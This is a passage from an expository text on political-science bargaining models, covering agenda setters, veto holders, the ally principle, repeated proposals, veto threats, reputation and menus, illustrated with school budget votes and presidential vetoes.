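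Second votes provide somewhat better evidence of ambitious boards. Of the 142 districts that lost the first vote, 120 tried again and 65 of those won. The average Yes vote in these second votes was about 50%, whatever the size of the district. A board that had simply misjudged the median voter should have come back with a proposal that many more people liked. But districts that lose once are likely to be places where support for any increase is weak.

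Boards may also differ from voters about what to buy. *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025) examines 7,511 votes on school bonds, which pay for buildings and repairs, in eight states between 1995 and 2017. In its model, a board decides whether to propose a bond, how large to make it and what to spend it on, knowing that a larger bond is less likely to pass. The paper estimates that voters preferred more classroom space while boards preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. Because the model assumes that boards set the agenda and have their own aims, these estimates measure the disagreement but do not test whether boards control the agenda.

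Biasi and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if California had not lowered the majority required for school bonds from two-thirds to 55% in 2000. A lower requirement strengthens the setter, because the board can ignore more of the voters who want to spend least. In the simulation, districts under the old rule would have invested substantially less, in much the same mix of projects, and student achievement would have grown 19% less. House prices would have grown about as much as they did. If the additional buildings had been worth much less to residents than they cost in taxes, the lower requirement should have held prices down. The work is still in progress, but it suggests that the boards' extra spending was worth roughly what residents paid for it.

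## When the drafter and the veto holder want nearly the same thing

Many New York boards won their budget votes easily, which suggests they asked for roughly what their voters wanted. In the model, such a board does voters little harm even though only it may propose a budget. The amount of harm depends on how far the drafter's ideal point is from the veto holder's, and on how far the veto holder's is from the status quo.

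### The veto holder's loss

A drafter whose ideal point s lies in the acceptance set gets it, which leaves the veto holder |s − v| away from what it wants. Otherwise the veto holder ends up |v − q| away, whether or not anything passes. One formula therefore covers every case of the single proposal:

veto holder's loss = min(|s − v|, |v − q|)

Suppose again that the voter wants 40 and a failed vote would bring 10. A board that wants 45 gets it, which is 5 more than she wants, and a board that wants 60 gets it, which is 20 more. A board that wants 90 gets only 70, because she rejects anything higher, so the result is 30 more than she wants instead of 50. The table adds two other status quos.

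| Disagreement between board and voter | Voter's loss if q = 0 | Voter's loss if q = 10 | Voter's loss if q = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

When the board and the veto holder disagree by 5, the status quo makes no difference. The board could threaten to close the schools, but that would only help it pass budgets it doesn't want. When they disagree by 50, the veto limits the harm the board can do, and a board that disagreed by 500 would do no more harm than one that disagreed by 50.

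A small improvement in agreement may therefore be worth nothing to the voter. When q is 10, a voter whose board is 50 away gains nothing by replacing it with one that is 35 away. She gains only if the new board is closer than 30. In all of these examples the board prefers 40 to the status quo, so the voter would lose nothing if she could write the proposal herself. Her loss when the board proposes is therefore what the right to propose would be worth to her. With a nearly agreeing board that right is worth only 5, and in that sense agreement is a substitute for proposal power.

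### More than one issue

Most decisions involve several issues at once. Cameron and McCarty noted that most predictions of the simple models would carry over to such decisions if each side acts as a single person. The loss formula carries over unchanged if both sides judge outcomes by straight-line distance.

With two issues, the acceptance set is a disc centered on v, with q on its edge. If s lies inside the disc, the drafter proposes it and it passes. If s lies outside, the drafter proposes the point of the disc nearest to s. That point is on the edge, because from anywhere inside the disc the drafter could move closer to s and still win approval. Every point on the edge is |v − q| away from v, so the loss is again the smaller of |v − s| and |v − q|. The same reasoning works in three or more dimensions, where the acceptance set is a ball.

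Wanting nearly the same thing no longer protects the veto holder if the drafter is indifferent to one of the issues. Suppose a board drafts a budget for teaching and buildings, and a voter who wants 40 for each can only accept or reject it. If she rejects it, teaching gets 10 and buildings get 40. The board also wants 40 for teaching and doesn't care about buildings. The voter will accept 40 for teaching with anything from 10 to 70 for buildings, and the board finds all of these equally good. She could lose anywhere from 0 to 30, even though the board agrees with her on everything it cares about. If the board picked the buildings figure at random from that range, she would lose 15 on average. If a builder who wants 70 did the board a small favor, she would lose 30.

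An indifferent board is easier to deal with than a hostile one because it has no reason to refuse if the voter asks for 40 beforehand. The harm therefore depends on whether she knows to ask and whether someone else asks first.

A small average disagreement can be misleading too. Suppose there are ten programs, and the voter wants 40 for each but will get 10 for each if nothing passes. The board agrees with her on nine of them and wants 90 for the tenth, so they disagree by 5 on average. If she votes on each program separately, she loses 30 on the tenth, the same amount she would lose on it if the board disagreed with her by 50 on every program.

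She does even worse on that program if the board puts all ten into one package. If she refuses, every program gets 30 less than she wants, which is a straight-line distance of about 95 from her ideal package. The board's ideal package is only 50 away from hers, so she accepts it, and the tenth program gets 90 instead of 70. She could stop the overspending only by giving up the money that both sides want for the other nine.

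Kim and Rothenberg found a similar result for advice in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk and Delegation*. In their model, lobbies with expertise on different issues advise a legislator, who can learn everything they know only if each lobby's preference on its own issue matches the legislator's exactly.

### Choosing an ally

If agreement protects the veto holder, a party that has to let someone else draft should choose someone who shares its aims. Political scientists call this the *ally principle* and usually state it for full delegation, where a *principal* lets an *agent* decide outright. A principal without a veto loses the whole distance |s − v|, however large, so it has more reason to choose an ally than a principal that can still refuse.

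Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined which assumptions such results depend on. Surprisingly few of the results depended on risk aversion, and surprisingly many depended on the assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports their finding that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims, but fails when agents differ in ability or are not fully informed. For example, a principal may do better with an expert who disagrees by 5 than with a perfect ally who tends to miss the target by 15.

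Jo added an exception inside organizations. In Jo's model, a subordinate writes a draft, and a boss can either accept it or change it at a cost. If the boss judges outcomes by their distance from the boss's ideal and a change costs 4, the subordinate can move the outcome up to 4 away from that ideal before the boss will change it. The boss loses the smaller of the disagreement and the cost of revision. The veto holder's loss has the same formula, with the distance to the status quo in place of the cost of revision, so a party that may rewrite a draft can be in much the same position as one that can only refuse it.

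Suppose a legislature wants an outcome of 0 from an agency whose staff want 10. If it appoints a boss who also wants 0, the staff draft 4 and the boss lets it stand. If it appoints a boss who wants −4, the staff draft 0, because the boss would change anything higher. The legislature therefore gets the outcome it wants by appointing a boss who disagrees with the staff even more than it does.

Tests of the ally principle have given mixed results, partly because researchers lack a good measure of what agencies want. Most have instead tested whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. According to Jo's review, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government after the Second World War, while Volden found no such connection in state welfare programs between 1935 and 1996. Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan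 Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, also challenged the idea that officials get more latitude when they are politically aligned with the people they serve. These studies do not quite settle whom a principal should choose, because a legislature might give a distant agent more discretion than a close one and still prefer the close one.

### Why a legislature might give up amendments

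Drafters often know more than the people who approve their drafts. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, used this to explain why a majority of the US House of Representatives, which can set the House's rules, would restrict its own choices by limiting or banning amendments to committee bills. The House commonly did this by the last decades of the nineteenth century.

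In their model, the outcome of a policy p is x = p + w, where w is something the legislators can't control, such as the effect of weather on farm incomes. The full chamber, or *floor*, first chooses an open or a closed rule. A committee then decides whether to pay for research that reveals w only to the committee, and then proposes a bill. The floor knows whether the committee did the research but not what it found.

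Under an open rule, the floor would use anything it learned to get its own ideal outcome, so a committee that wants higher farm incomes has a reason to make farmers' other income look lower than it is. The floor expects this and treats the bill as weaker evidence, so it learns only the rough range in which w lies. The committee then has less reason to pay for research, because the findings will barely affect the law.

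Under a closed rule, an informed committee can often write a bill that produces its own ideal outcome, and the floor accepts it because the status quo would be worse. The floor benefits from a policy that fits the facts, though it loses something because the outcome leans toward the committee's preferences.

The table applies Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas to a case where w is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 and the status quo is the policy the floor would choose without research. They measured losses as squared distances, so large errors count heavily. If the committee does no research, the floor's expected loss is 833 under either rule.

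| Distance between committee and floor | Floor's loss, open rule with research | Floor's loss, closed rule with research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 159 | 32 |
| 10 | 308 | 153 |
| 15 | 433 | 405 |

When the committee wants nearly what the floor wants, the floor does much better by giving up its right to amend. In this example, the closed rule is better up to a distance of about 16. Beyond that, the floor should grant a closed rule only if the committee would otherwise skip the research, and it should always keep the open rule for a very distant committee. The model thus supports a drafting monopoly only for drafters who know something useful and whose preferences are close to the floor's.

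Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrated this with energy policy in the 1970s, when several sessions of Congress ended without a national energy law despite wide demand for one. The House set up a special committee with its own staff, which made research easier. Its members were also more moderate than those of many committees that had shared responsibility for energy. The case fits the model but does not test it, since the House could have had other reasons for choosing moderates.

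### When agreement does not last

The case for relying on a friendly drafter assumes that neither side's aims will change. Suppose the board that wanted 45 loses an election to one that wants 90. The voter's loss rises from 5 to 30, and she can't propose a return to the old budget. If instead the voter comes to want 80 while the board still wants 45, the board proposes 45 and she accepts it, although it is 35 less than she wants.

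The status quo can also worsen unnoticed during a long period of agreement. While the board wants 45, the voter has no reason to mind if the result of a failed vote falls from 10 to 0. But if a board that wants 90 then takes over, she loses 40 instead of 30.

The two sides could agree in advance that the board will always propose something close to 40, but the promise may be impossible to enforce. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argued that bosses can only lend their authority because they can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Delegation therefore rests on an informal understanding that both have reason to keep. A drafter who promises restraint likewise keeps the sole right to propose and can break the promise later.

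*Embracing the Enemy* (Delgado-Vega and Schneider, 2024) shows how this problem can change the choice of an ally. In each period, two agents compete for the right to set policy. A principal can't set policy herself, but she can improve either agent's chances of leading. At first she backs the "friend," whose aims are closer to hers. But once the "enemy" has gained the lead, she does better to back him persistently in return for more moderate policies. If she always backed the friend, as the ally principle prescribes, she would give up her influence over the enemy.

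That bargain depends on the principal keeping her word, and political deals often have no third party to enforce them. If she agrees completely with her friend, she is tempted to return to him. Then either the agents value leading enough to sustain the whole arrangement, or cooperation breaks down entirely.

A change in the drafter's aims matters less to a veto holder that can easily replace the drafter. If the voter's close board has a 10% chance of being replaced by one that wants 90, her expected loss for the year rises from 5 to 7.5. That may be tolerable if she can help vote the new board out, but she loses 30 every year it stays. The House floor is better protected because it can return to an open rule when a committee's aims drift. A second drafter would help the voter only if it didn't share the first one's new aims.

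A principal who can't tell what a drafter wants may be able to limit the drafter's choices instead. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) studied a principal who hands many decisions to an agent with unknown preferences. The best protection against the worst kind of agent can be a ranking, a quota or a budget that covers all the decisions together, because every type of agent then behaves as if it shared the principal's aims. For example, a superintendent who must divide a fixed sum among ten schools can't act on a preference for higher total spending and can only decide which schools need the money most. But the fixed sum wouldn't stop a superintendent from favoring one school.

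## Repeated proposals and a status quo that moves

A board that loses a budget vote can often propose again, and a president can veto the same bill year after year. In the model in *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo 2002), a patient veto holder can't get a better offer by holding out. Only one party can make proposals in this model, but it can make as many as it likes, which Primo considered typical of political bargaining in the United States. The setter gets what it would get in Romer and Rosenthal's single vote, regardless of patience or the number of rounds.

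### Why holding out does not work

Suppose again that the voter wants 40 and the board wants 100. Spending stays at 10 in every year she refuses, and any budget she accepts stays in force permanently. In a single vote the board would get 70, because 70 and 10 are both 30 away from her ideal.

Now suppose the board can make up to ten proposals, one a year. If she has refused nine times, the tenth proposal is an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the board proposes 70. If she refuses in the ninth year, she therefore loses 30 that year and another 30 the next. In the proof that Cameron and McCarty sketch, a payoff one year later counts for δ times as much, where δ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Refusing in the ninth year gives her −30(1 + δ), and accepting a budget x gives her −|x − 40|(1 + δ). The factor (1 + δ) cancels, so she accepts the same budgets in the ninth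 year as in the tenth. Repeating the argument for each earlier year shows that the board proposes 70 in the first year and she accepts.

If the proposals never run out, there is no last year to reason back from. Results called *folk theorems* show that many repeated games then have a large number of possible outcomes, because players can reward each other for cooperating and punish each other for refusing. Primo showed that no folk theorem applies here and that 70 is still the only outcome. Each side can block any change to the status quo, so neither can punish the other by imposing something worse.

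Suppose δ is 0.9 and the voter expects the board to give in next year and offer 40. If she refuses today, she loses 30 for one year, which is equivalent to losing 3 every year from now on. She would therefore accept 43 today, and the board has no reason to offer anything lower. But the same will be true next year, so the best she can expect then is 43, which makes her willing to accept 45.7 today. Repeating the argument raises the figure to 70. If the voter is more patient, each step is smaller, but the steps still end at 70.

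Cameron found the same offers in a two-round model where Congress can override the veto and the override player changes at random between rounds. Primo also suggested that term limits may have little effect on a president's veto power, since it doesn't matter how long the president can hold out. All of this assumes that the setter knows what the veto holder wants. When the setter doesn't know, as in Spencerport, it can learn from a refusal and make a better offer.

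### When each decision becomes the next status quo

Bargaining ends in Primo's model once a proposal is accepted. But a tax law or a pension program stays in force only until another replaces it, so the policy that passes today becomes the status quo for the next proposal.

This changes little for a single veto holder whose tastes stay the same. After accepting 70, the voter will refuse anything higher. But a temporary change in taste can hurt her. If she wants 75 for one year, the board can move spending from 70 to 80. When she goes back to wanting 40, only the board can propose a cut, and it won't. She is now 40 away from her ideal. If she had refused every proposal from the start, she would be only 30 away.

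A setter can do far more with a moving status quo if they need only a majority, not the consent of any particular person. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a setter who makes a fixed number of proposals. Each proposal faces the current status quo in a majority vote, and the winner becomes the status quo for the next round. Only the policy left after the last round takes effect. Their example has four policies, here called A to D, and can arise with three voters.

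| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setter | A | B | C | D |
| Voter 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |

The status quo is D, which all three voters prefer to A. But C beats D by two votes to one, B beats C, and A beats B. If the voters think only about the current vote, the setter can propose C, then B, then A, and win each time. McKelvey described this kind of manipulation in 1976.

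Ali and colleagues showed that voters who look ahead don't stop the setter, even though the setter in their model can't commit to later proposals. In the last round, the setter proposes the policy it likes best among those that beat the status quo. It therefore moves policy from D to C, from C to B, or from B to A.

Suppose the status quo is C in the second of three rounds and the setter proposes B. The voters know that passing B will lead to A in the last round and that rejecting it will lead to B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they pass it. If the status quo is still D in the second round, the final outcome will be B by the same reasoning. When the setter proposes C in the first round, passing it therefore leads to A and rejecting it leads to B, so voters 1 and 3 again vote Yes. Voter 3 would rather keep D, but rejecting C leads to B, which voter 3 likes least.

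If the setter had to announce its whole list of proposals in advance, rather than adapt as it went, voters who look ahead would let it have only B.

Ali and colleagues call a choice *manipulable* if, for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the setter to get its favorite policy, or come as close to it as one likes, from any starting point, given enough rounds.

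The school budget examples are safe from this, because a choice along a single line is generally not manipulable. Once spending lies between the median voter's ideal and the board's, a majority will refuse any further increase. However, choices with three or more issues are almost always manipulable if people judge policies by straight-line distance from their ideal. So are choices about dividing money. If any voter has some of the money, the setter can propose taking it and sharing it among everyone else, who will then vote in favor. A setter who faces a one-issue choice can therefore gain by bundling it with other issues or with local spending projects.

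### What one veto changes

Taking from one voter at a time works only if the setter can pass each proposal without that voter's support. For choices about dividing money and similar goods, Ali and colleagues calculated how many rounds are enough. If k of n voters must agree, it takes n/(n − k) rounds, rounded up. With 100 voters, that is 3 rounds when 60 must agree, 10 when 90 must agree and 100 when 99 must agree. When all 100 must agree, the formula divides by zero, and no number of rounds is enough. Their general result for such choices covers only what they call *veto-proof* rules, under which no single voter's support is necessary.

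A voter whose consent the setter always needs can refuse every proposal and keep the original status quo, so in the four-policy example looking ahead can never leave that voter with a policy it likes less than D. If a proposal needs a majority that includes voter 2, the setter moves policy from D to C and then to B, and voter 2 refuses A. If voter 3 has the veto, the process stops at C, and if voter 1 has it, nothing passes and D remains. In each case the veto holder gets its favorite policy, but a veto does not guarantee that.

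A veto protects only its holder. If a veto holder has $30 of $100 and two other voters share the rest, the setter may be able to take up to $70 from those two and leave the veto holder's $30 alone.

### Voters who protect each other

The setter's success in the four-policy example also depends on a deadline. If the setter can keep reopening the question, moving to B will always lead to A. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so once the status quo is C, they reject B and the policy stays at C.

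Diermeier and Fong (2010) used this idea in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* to show that a permanent setter may be weaker when it can change its mind. In their model, only the setter can propose, no single voter has a veto, and every policy stays in force until a majority replaces it. Suppose three players divide 10 units, starting with 3 for the setter, 3 for player 2 and 4 for player 3. The setter also votes, so it needs one other vote. If they decide only once, the setter takes 7, leaves player 2 with 3 and gives player 3 nothing.

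If the setter can propose again, player 2 should refuse this division of 7 units for the setter, 3 for player 2 and none for player 3. Player 3 would have no units to lose, so it would be indifferent to a later proposal that gave the setter all 10 and would let it pass. To protect its own share, player 2 therefore accepts only a division that leaves player 3 with at least 3 units, which reduces the setter's share from 7 to 4.

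The protection is fragile in some respects. Diermeier and Fong called the assumption of indivisible units critical to their main results. In an earlier draft from 2008, they also described other equilibria, in which the setter chooses its partners at random and eventually captures almost everything. Those equilibria disappear if the legislature must first agree to discuss the issue.

Ali and colleagues accept that endless reconsideration limits the setter, but doubt that it is common. A legislature can't keep negotiating this year's budget after the year ends. When a simple majority decides a question about money, the setter needs only three rounds between learning of the deadline and reaching it. Their model also implies that a setter may want to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or tying its proposal to the date the government reaches its debt limit. Diermeier and Fong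 were thinking of policies such as Social Security, which continue until someone changes them, and expected setters to be stronger in decisions that no one can reverse, such as an invasion.

### Veto players who may also propose

A moving status quo can favor a veto player who sometimes gets to propose. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models a committee that repeatedly divides a dollar, where each division remains in effect until the members agree on a new one. The proposer is drawn at random each time. One member has a veto and, unlike the veto holders discussed so far, may also be drawn as proposer.

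*Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the veto player eventually gets almost the whole dollar, whatever division the members start with and however patient they are. If the members are impatient enough, giving everything to the veto player is the only stable division. Roughly speaking, the veto player can use its own turns to take from the other members one at a time, and they can't take back what it has gained.

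The right to propose matters even in this model. In the discussion-paper version, *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, the veto player approaches full control more slowly when it has less power over the agenda and when the members are more patient. Diermeier and Myerson showed in 1994 that when a group divides a dollar, a veto player who can never propose gets nothing if all the other members can sometimes propose.

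### Setters who can punish a refusal

In Primo's result, the veto holder receives its status-quo payoff because the setter cannot make refusing a proposal worse for it. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer 2012) shows what can happen when the setter is able to make refusal worse.

In one example, a setter makes one proposal in each of two periods to legislators from 100 districts. Each proposal would tax every district $10,000, raising $1 million. If a majority refuses, there is no tax. In the second period, the setter gives $10,001 to each of 51 districts, whose legislators vote Yes because their districts gain $1 each, and keeps the remaining $489,949.

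In the first period the setter proposes to keep the whole million and warns that anyone who votes No will not be among the 51 legislators included in the second period. A legislator who expects the other 99 to vote Yes can't stop the proposal, and voting No would mean a certain loss of $10,000 in the second period. Voting Yes keeps a 51% chance of being included, which reduces the expected second-period loss to about $4,899. Everyone votes Yes, and each district expects to lose about $14,899 over the two periods, although it would have lost nothing if the legislators had refused both proposals.

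The setter loses nothing by carrying out this threat, since any 51 districts will do equally well. Even a small chance of exclusion is enough. Dahm and Glazer thought this might explain how Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House from 1903 to 1911, had great power without consistently punishing opponents. They also cited Senator James Buckley, who tried to delete 44 public works projects in committee. The other members voted down all his amendments and then cut the projects in his own state.

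The threat is weaker when legislators know that their own votes could decide the result, as when they vote one after another. In a version with three legislators and a discount factor of 0.9, the setter then has to return about 55% of the first tax. The legislators still end up worse off than if both proposals had failed. In *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, Dahm and Glazer (2015) point to entitlements as another protection, because the setter can't take these legally guaranteed benefits away from opponents.

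Requiring unanimous consent in the second period would remove the threat, since the setter could no longer leave anyone out. A true veto holder is therefore safe from this punishment. But Dahm and Glazer noted that the setter could instead threaten to withhold something else scarce that it controls, such as campaign money or committee seats.

Suppose the board in the earlier example can also close a bus route, and the voter values the route as much as moving spending 20 units closer to her ideal. If refusing the budget means losing the route, she will accept spending of up to 90. That is 50 away from her ideal, whereas the status quo with the bus route was only 30 away. She has to believe that the board would close the route, which is easiest to believe if the board can afford only one of two routes and doesn't care which.

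## How a veto holder gains from uncertainty, threats, reputation and delegation

Primo's patient veto holder gained nothing by holding out because the setter knew exactly what the veto holder would accept. The Spencerport board did not know what its voters would accept, and Congress often does not know what a president will accept. A setter who has to guess may ask for too much and get nothing, or play safe and ask for less than it could have gotten. On average, the setter does worse than it would if it knew, and some veto holders benefit.

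### When the setter has to guess

Cameron and McCarty explained this with a president who may be one of two types. The status quo is 0 and Congress's ideal point is 1. An "extreme" president wants 0.25 and a "moderate" one wants 0.6. Congress knows only the probability π that the president is extreme. Each side again judges an outcome by its distance from that side's ideal point.

The extreme president accepts any bill up to 0.5, and the moderate accepts any bill up to 1.2, which includes Congress's ideal point of 1. If Congress proposes 0.5, either type signs and the outcome is 0.5 from Congress's ideal. If it proposes 1, a moderate signs and Congress gets its ideal, but an extreme president vetoes and the outcome is 1 away. The expected loss from proposing 1 is therefore π, the probability that the president is extreme, so Congress proposes 1 if π is below one half.

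This explains why vetoes occur. When π is 0.4, Congress does better by proposing 1, even though the president vetoes it four times in ten. Each veto is wasteful because Congress and an extreme president would both have preferred a policy of 0.4 to the status quo. Cameron and Gibson compared vetoes to wars, strikes and lawsuits, which are also hard to explain if both sides know in advance what the other would settle for.

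Disagreement makes vetoes more likely. If Congress wanted only 0.7, the safe bill would be just 0.2 from its ideal, and Congress would risk a veto only if π were below about 0.29. If it wanted 0.5 or less, either president would sign its ideal bill.

Only the moderate president gains from the uncertainty. When π is above one half, he gets 0.5, which is 0.1 from his ideal. If Congress knew he was moderate, it would propose 1, which is 0.4 from his ideal. The extreme president gains nothing, because 0.5 is as bad for him as the status quo. Uncertainty therefore helps a veto holder whom the setter could mistake for a tougher one, so he has a reason to encourage the mistake.

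### Threats that cost nothing

A president can threaten a veto before Congress writes the bill. Matthews (1989), whose model Cameron and McCarty describe, showed that such threats can carry some information, even though presidents face no penalty for making them and a moderate president can make the same threat as an extreme one.

Suppose the president could also be an "accommodating" type who wants 0.9, and that the probabilities are 40% extreme, 30% moderate and 30% accommodating. If nobody says anything, Congress proposes 1 and faces a 40% chance of a veto.

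If the president speaks first, the accommodating type has no reason to threaten, because a successful threat would bring a bill of 0.5, which is 0.4 from his ideal, while a bill of 1 is only 0.1 away. The other two types do threaten. A threat rules out the accommodating type and raises the probability of an extreme president to 57%, so Congress responds by proposing 0.5. The president vetoes nothing, and the moderate gets 0.5 instead of 1. Congress knows that some of the threats are bluffs, but listening to them still reduces its expected loss from 0.4 to 0.35.

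The moderate is bluffing, because he would have signed a bill of 1. Congress cannot tell him apart from the extreme president by what he says, since a moderate who admitted his type would get exactly that bill. Threats in Matthews's model therefore give Congress only partial information about the president's preferences.

Threats stop working if the accommodating type is tempted to bluff too. If his ideal is 0.7 instead of 0.9, he prefers 0.5 to 1, so he makes the same threat as everyone else. A threat then carries no information, so Congress goes back to proposing 1.

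### Refusing an acceptable bill

A veto is more convincing than a threat because a president who vetoes a bill risks losing it altogether. Suppose Congress can make a second offer after a veto, but with probability ρ the bill dies first, perhaps because other business crowds it out. Congress might then propose 1 and lower its offer to 0.5 if the president vetoes that.

This works as a way of telling the types apart only if the moderate accepts the first offer, which leaves him 0.4 from his ideal. If he refuses, he ends up 0.1 away if Congress makes the second offer and 0.6 away if the bill dies. His expected loss from refusing is

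0.1(1 − ρ) + 0.6ρ = 0.1 + 0.5ρ

and this is at least 0.4 only if ρ is at least 0.6. The bill must be more likely to die than to return.

If the risk is lower, a moderate president who expects the concession will also use a *strategic veto*, refusing a bill they prefer to the status quo in the hope of a better one. But if too many moderates do this, a veto is no longer good evidence that the president is extreme, and Congress has less reason to concede.

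The possibility of a second offer also makes Congress bolder in the first round. If ρ is 0.6, haggling is better for Congress than the safe offer whenever π is below 0.625. With only one offer, the threshold is 0.5. An extreme president will therefore veto more bills.

Cameron and McCarty report that some types of president veto strategically in the first round when the president's ideal point could lie anywhere in a range. Cameron argued that important bills are less likely to die after a veto because powerful supporters keep them alive. Bargaining over them should therefore be harder, with more vetoes, smaller concessions and more second vetoes. Vetoes of important bills should become rarer toward the end of a legislative session, when little time remains for a better offer.

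### Reputation across issues

A president can also refuse one bill to get better terms on another. In *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, McCarty (1997) studied a legislature that makes one offer on each of a series of policies and learns about the president as it goes.

Suppose there are two bills on different subjects, with the same ideal points as before and π at 0.4. If Congress proposes 1 on the first bill, a moderate president who vetoes it ends up 0.6 from his ideal instead of 0.4, a loss of 0.2. If Congress then takes him for an extreme one, it proposes 0.5 on the second bill instead of 1, and he gains 0.3.

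Congress can remove this temptation by proposing 0.9 on the first bill. The moderate would lose 0.3 by refusing, as much as he could gain later, so he signs. Congress learns that he is a moderate and proposes 1 on the second bill. The moderate has gained 0.1 without having to refuse a bill to build a reputation. McCarty's model predicts this kind of "honeymoon", in which Congress accommodates a new president early and concedes less as the term goes on.

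A president gains little from reputation when few decisions remain, when his views on one subject are a poor guide to his views on the next, or when he and Congress mostly agree. Cameron and McCarty report that McCarty found support for the president in Congress declining over time under divided government but not under unified government, as the model predicts. This evidence is indirect, because support could fall for reasons unrelated to the content of bills. McCarty and Poole had already found evidence of a honeymoon in 1995, using estimates of the positions of the bills themselves.

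In these models, a reputation is a belief about what the president wants. Jarvis (2016), in *The Bait and Switch*, objected that Congress may know what a president wants and still doubt that he will use the veto. Franklin Roosevelt sometimes asked his aides for "something I can veto" as a lesson to Congress. After Eisenhower failed to carry out a threat in 1958, Congress revived bills that earlier threats had killed, and it took several vetoes to restore his credibility. By some counts, George W. Bush made about 140 threats before his first veto in 2006, and some members of Congress had stopped taking them seriously as early as 2002.

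### Promises that are costly to break

Ingberman and Yao (1991) built a model in which veto threats work even though Congress knows exactly what the president wants. As Jarvis describes it, the president suffers if he backs down, so a public threat changes what he is willing to sign. The standard example is George H. W. Bush's 1988 promise of "no new taxes."

Suppose everyone knows that the president is the moderate, who wants 0.6, and he promises to veto any bill above 0.6. If breaking the promise would hurt him as much as a policy 0.6 away from his ideal, he has no reason to sign a bill above 0.6. Congress therefore proposes 0.6, the same policy he would have chosen if he wrote the bill himself.

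A weaker promise can leave the president worse off than no promise. If breaking it adds only 0.3 to his loss, Congress proposes 0.9, which is 0.3 from his ideal. Signing then gives him a total loss of 0.6, the same as the status quo, so he signs. Without the promise, he would have signed a bill of 1 and lost only 0.4. Bush, too, eventually accepted higher taxes, and many observers think the broken pledge contributed to his defeat in the next election.

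Jarvis doubted that voters usually punish empty threats in this way. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann compared Ingberman and Yao's model with Matthews's, using 443 episodes of bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1946 to 1992. According to Jarvis, they found that only Matthews's model fit the data well.

Stronger language in a veto threat does seem to indicate that a veto is more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) looked at bills that passed both chambers despite a threat. Vetoes were more common when the administration had said the president intended to veto the bill than when it had said his advisers would recommend a veto. Presidents may have felt bound by their own words, but they may also have saved the strongest language for the bills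 they disliked most.

### Giving the veto to someone tougher

A veto holder can let a tougher person decide instead of promising to be tough. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described using an agent as one way for a bargainer to bind himself. The formula for the acceptance set shows how much a veto holder can gain by delegating.

The moderate, who wants 0.6, can get exactly that by handing the veto to someone who wants 0.3. That person accepts anything up to 0.6, so Congress proposes 0.6. If the status quo is below the moderate's ideal and Congress wants more than he does, his best agent is someone whose ideal is halfway between the status quo and his own. The same idea underlies Jo's model, in which a legislature appoints a boss who disagrees with the staff more than the legislature does, although that boss revises drafts instead of vetoing them.

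The agent's threat is credible because the agent prefers the status quo to anything above 0.6. But the threat no longer works if the moderate can overrule the agent. Congress would then propose 1 and wait for him to do so, since he prefers 1 to the status quo.

An agent can also be too tough. One who wants 0.1 accepts nothing above 0.2, which is 0.4 from the moderate's ideal, so the moderate does no better than if he had kept the veto. An agent who wants 0 blocks every increase. Congress also has to know what the agent wants, because if it mistakes the agent for a moderate, it will propose a bill of 1 and the agent will veto it. The ally principle therefore applies to drafting but not to vetoing, since a party may want to give its veto to someone who doesn't share its aims.

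### Offering a menu

A setter who doesn't know what will pass can offer a menu of options, from which the veto holder may choose one or refuse them all. For example, a search committee may put forward several candidates, or Congress may authorize spending up to a limit and let the president choose the amount. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) studied this arrangement in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*.

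Menus help Congress even in the two-type example. If Congress offers a choice between 0.2 and 1, the extreme president takes 0.2. The moderate is 0.4 away from both and, by the usual assumption about ties, takes 1. Congress does better than if it proposed only 1, which the extreme president would veto. Congress can also offer 0.5 and 0.7. The extreme president then takes 0.5 and the moderate takes 0.7, which is better for Congress than getting 0.5 from both.

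| Probability that the president is extreme | Best single proposal | Congress's expected loss | Best menu | Congress's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 or 1 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 or 1 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.46 |

In the first two rows the extreme president also does much better, because he ends up 0.05 from his ideal instead of 0.25.

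Kartik and colleagues assumed that the veto holder's ideal point could lie anywhere in a range that includes points at or below the status quo. In some cases the setter does best to let the veto holder choose any policy between the status quo and the setter's own ideal point. A veto holder whose ideal point lies between the two can then choose it, so the setter gains very little from being the only player who can make proposals.

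To see why a setter would offer such a wide choice, suppose it removes the options between 0.4 and 0.6 from the menu. A veto holder who wants 0.45 will choose 0.4, which hurts the setter, and one who wants 0.55 will choose 0.6, which helps it. If low ideal points are more common than high ones, the setter loses more often than it gains. The same reasoning applies to any gap, so if ideal points become steadily less common between 0 and 1, the setter should offer the full range.

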